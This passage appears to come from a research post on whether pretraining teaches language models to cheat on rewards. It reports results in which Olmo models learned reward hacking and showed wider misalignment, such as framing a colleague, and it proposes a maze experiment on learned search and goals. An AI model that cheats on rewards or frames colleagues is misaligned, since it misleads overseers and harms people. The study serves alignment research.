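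Predicting the documents taught the models how to cheat but mostly did not make them cheat more. During training on reward, both Olmo models used this knowledge and learned to cheat, while neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat. This fits the argument that knowledge from pretraining makes such behavior easier to learn, but it also shows that training on reward doesn't always lead a model to use that knowledge.

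The wider misbehaviour was less consistent. The table gives results for the models that learned to cheat. The overall score is an average over six tests, and most of it came from one test, Frame Colleague.

| Model and run | Overall misalignment | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

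Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models in the same environment with the cheats disabled. The cheating 32-billion-parameter model was significantly more misaligned than its comparison model. The result for the smaller Olmo was less clear because its comparison model had also become somewhat misaligned. In two of the four models, predicting the documents raised misalignment before any training on reward. Prediction therefore changed how these models behaved, which is a problem for the view that prediction supplies only knowledge and reward supplies the goal. But the tests recorded only the models' outputs, so they can't show whether cheating gave any model a goal that it searched for ways to achieve.

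### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would compare three groups of networks that receive the same sparse-reward training and differ only in their pretraining. The first group would start from random weights. The second would first learn, without any reward, to predict the next image after random moves in many mazes. The third would train on the same images and moves, but with the next images shuffled so that they no longer matched the moves. Both pretrained groups would also learn to reconstruct the current image, so the shuffled group would learn what mazes look like but not where moves lead.

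The pretraining mazes would contain doors and balls in several colours, so that a network could learn shape and colour separately. During training on reward, every door would be red, and reaching one would earn 1, while everything else would earn 0. Some episodes would have to start near a door, or the networks that began with random weights might never succeed. Researchers would compare the groups once they reached the same success rate, because otherwise a difference in search might only reflect a difference in skill.

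To test for search, researchers would look inside each network for predictions of where untried moves lead, then alter those predictions. If they made an open corridor appear blocked in the network's model, an agent that plans should switch to another route. They would also look for a stored score for each route and check whether changing it changed the agent's choice. If an accurate model lowers the bar for search, the group that has one should show more search than the other two. If the shuffled group did equally well, the benefit would have come from better image features and not from learning what moves do.

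To see which of the two goals each group tends to learn, researchers would put the agents in new mazes with a blue door and a red ball. In a second version, they would add a few blue doors to the training and count how many the agents needed before they preferred doors to red balls. If pretrained concepts make the intended goal easier to learn, the group with the accurate model should need the fewest. Each group would need many runs, since repeated runs can differ as much as the two runs with the smaller Olmo model did.

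Researchers have already tried most parts of this experiment separately. Keller and colleagues compared agents that started from a reward-free world model with agents trained from scratch in Craftax, but measured scores, not goals. Lu and colleagues used shuffled observations as a control, though their agents learned prediction and reward together. Taufeeque and colleagues altered plans inside Sokoban agents trained from random weights. Brown and Young have the most suitable test of goals. Researchers could adapt their maze agents by adding the two kinds of pretraining and examining the networks for search.
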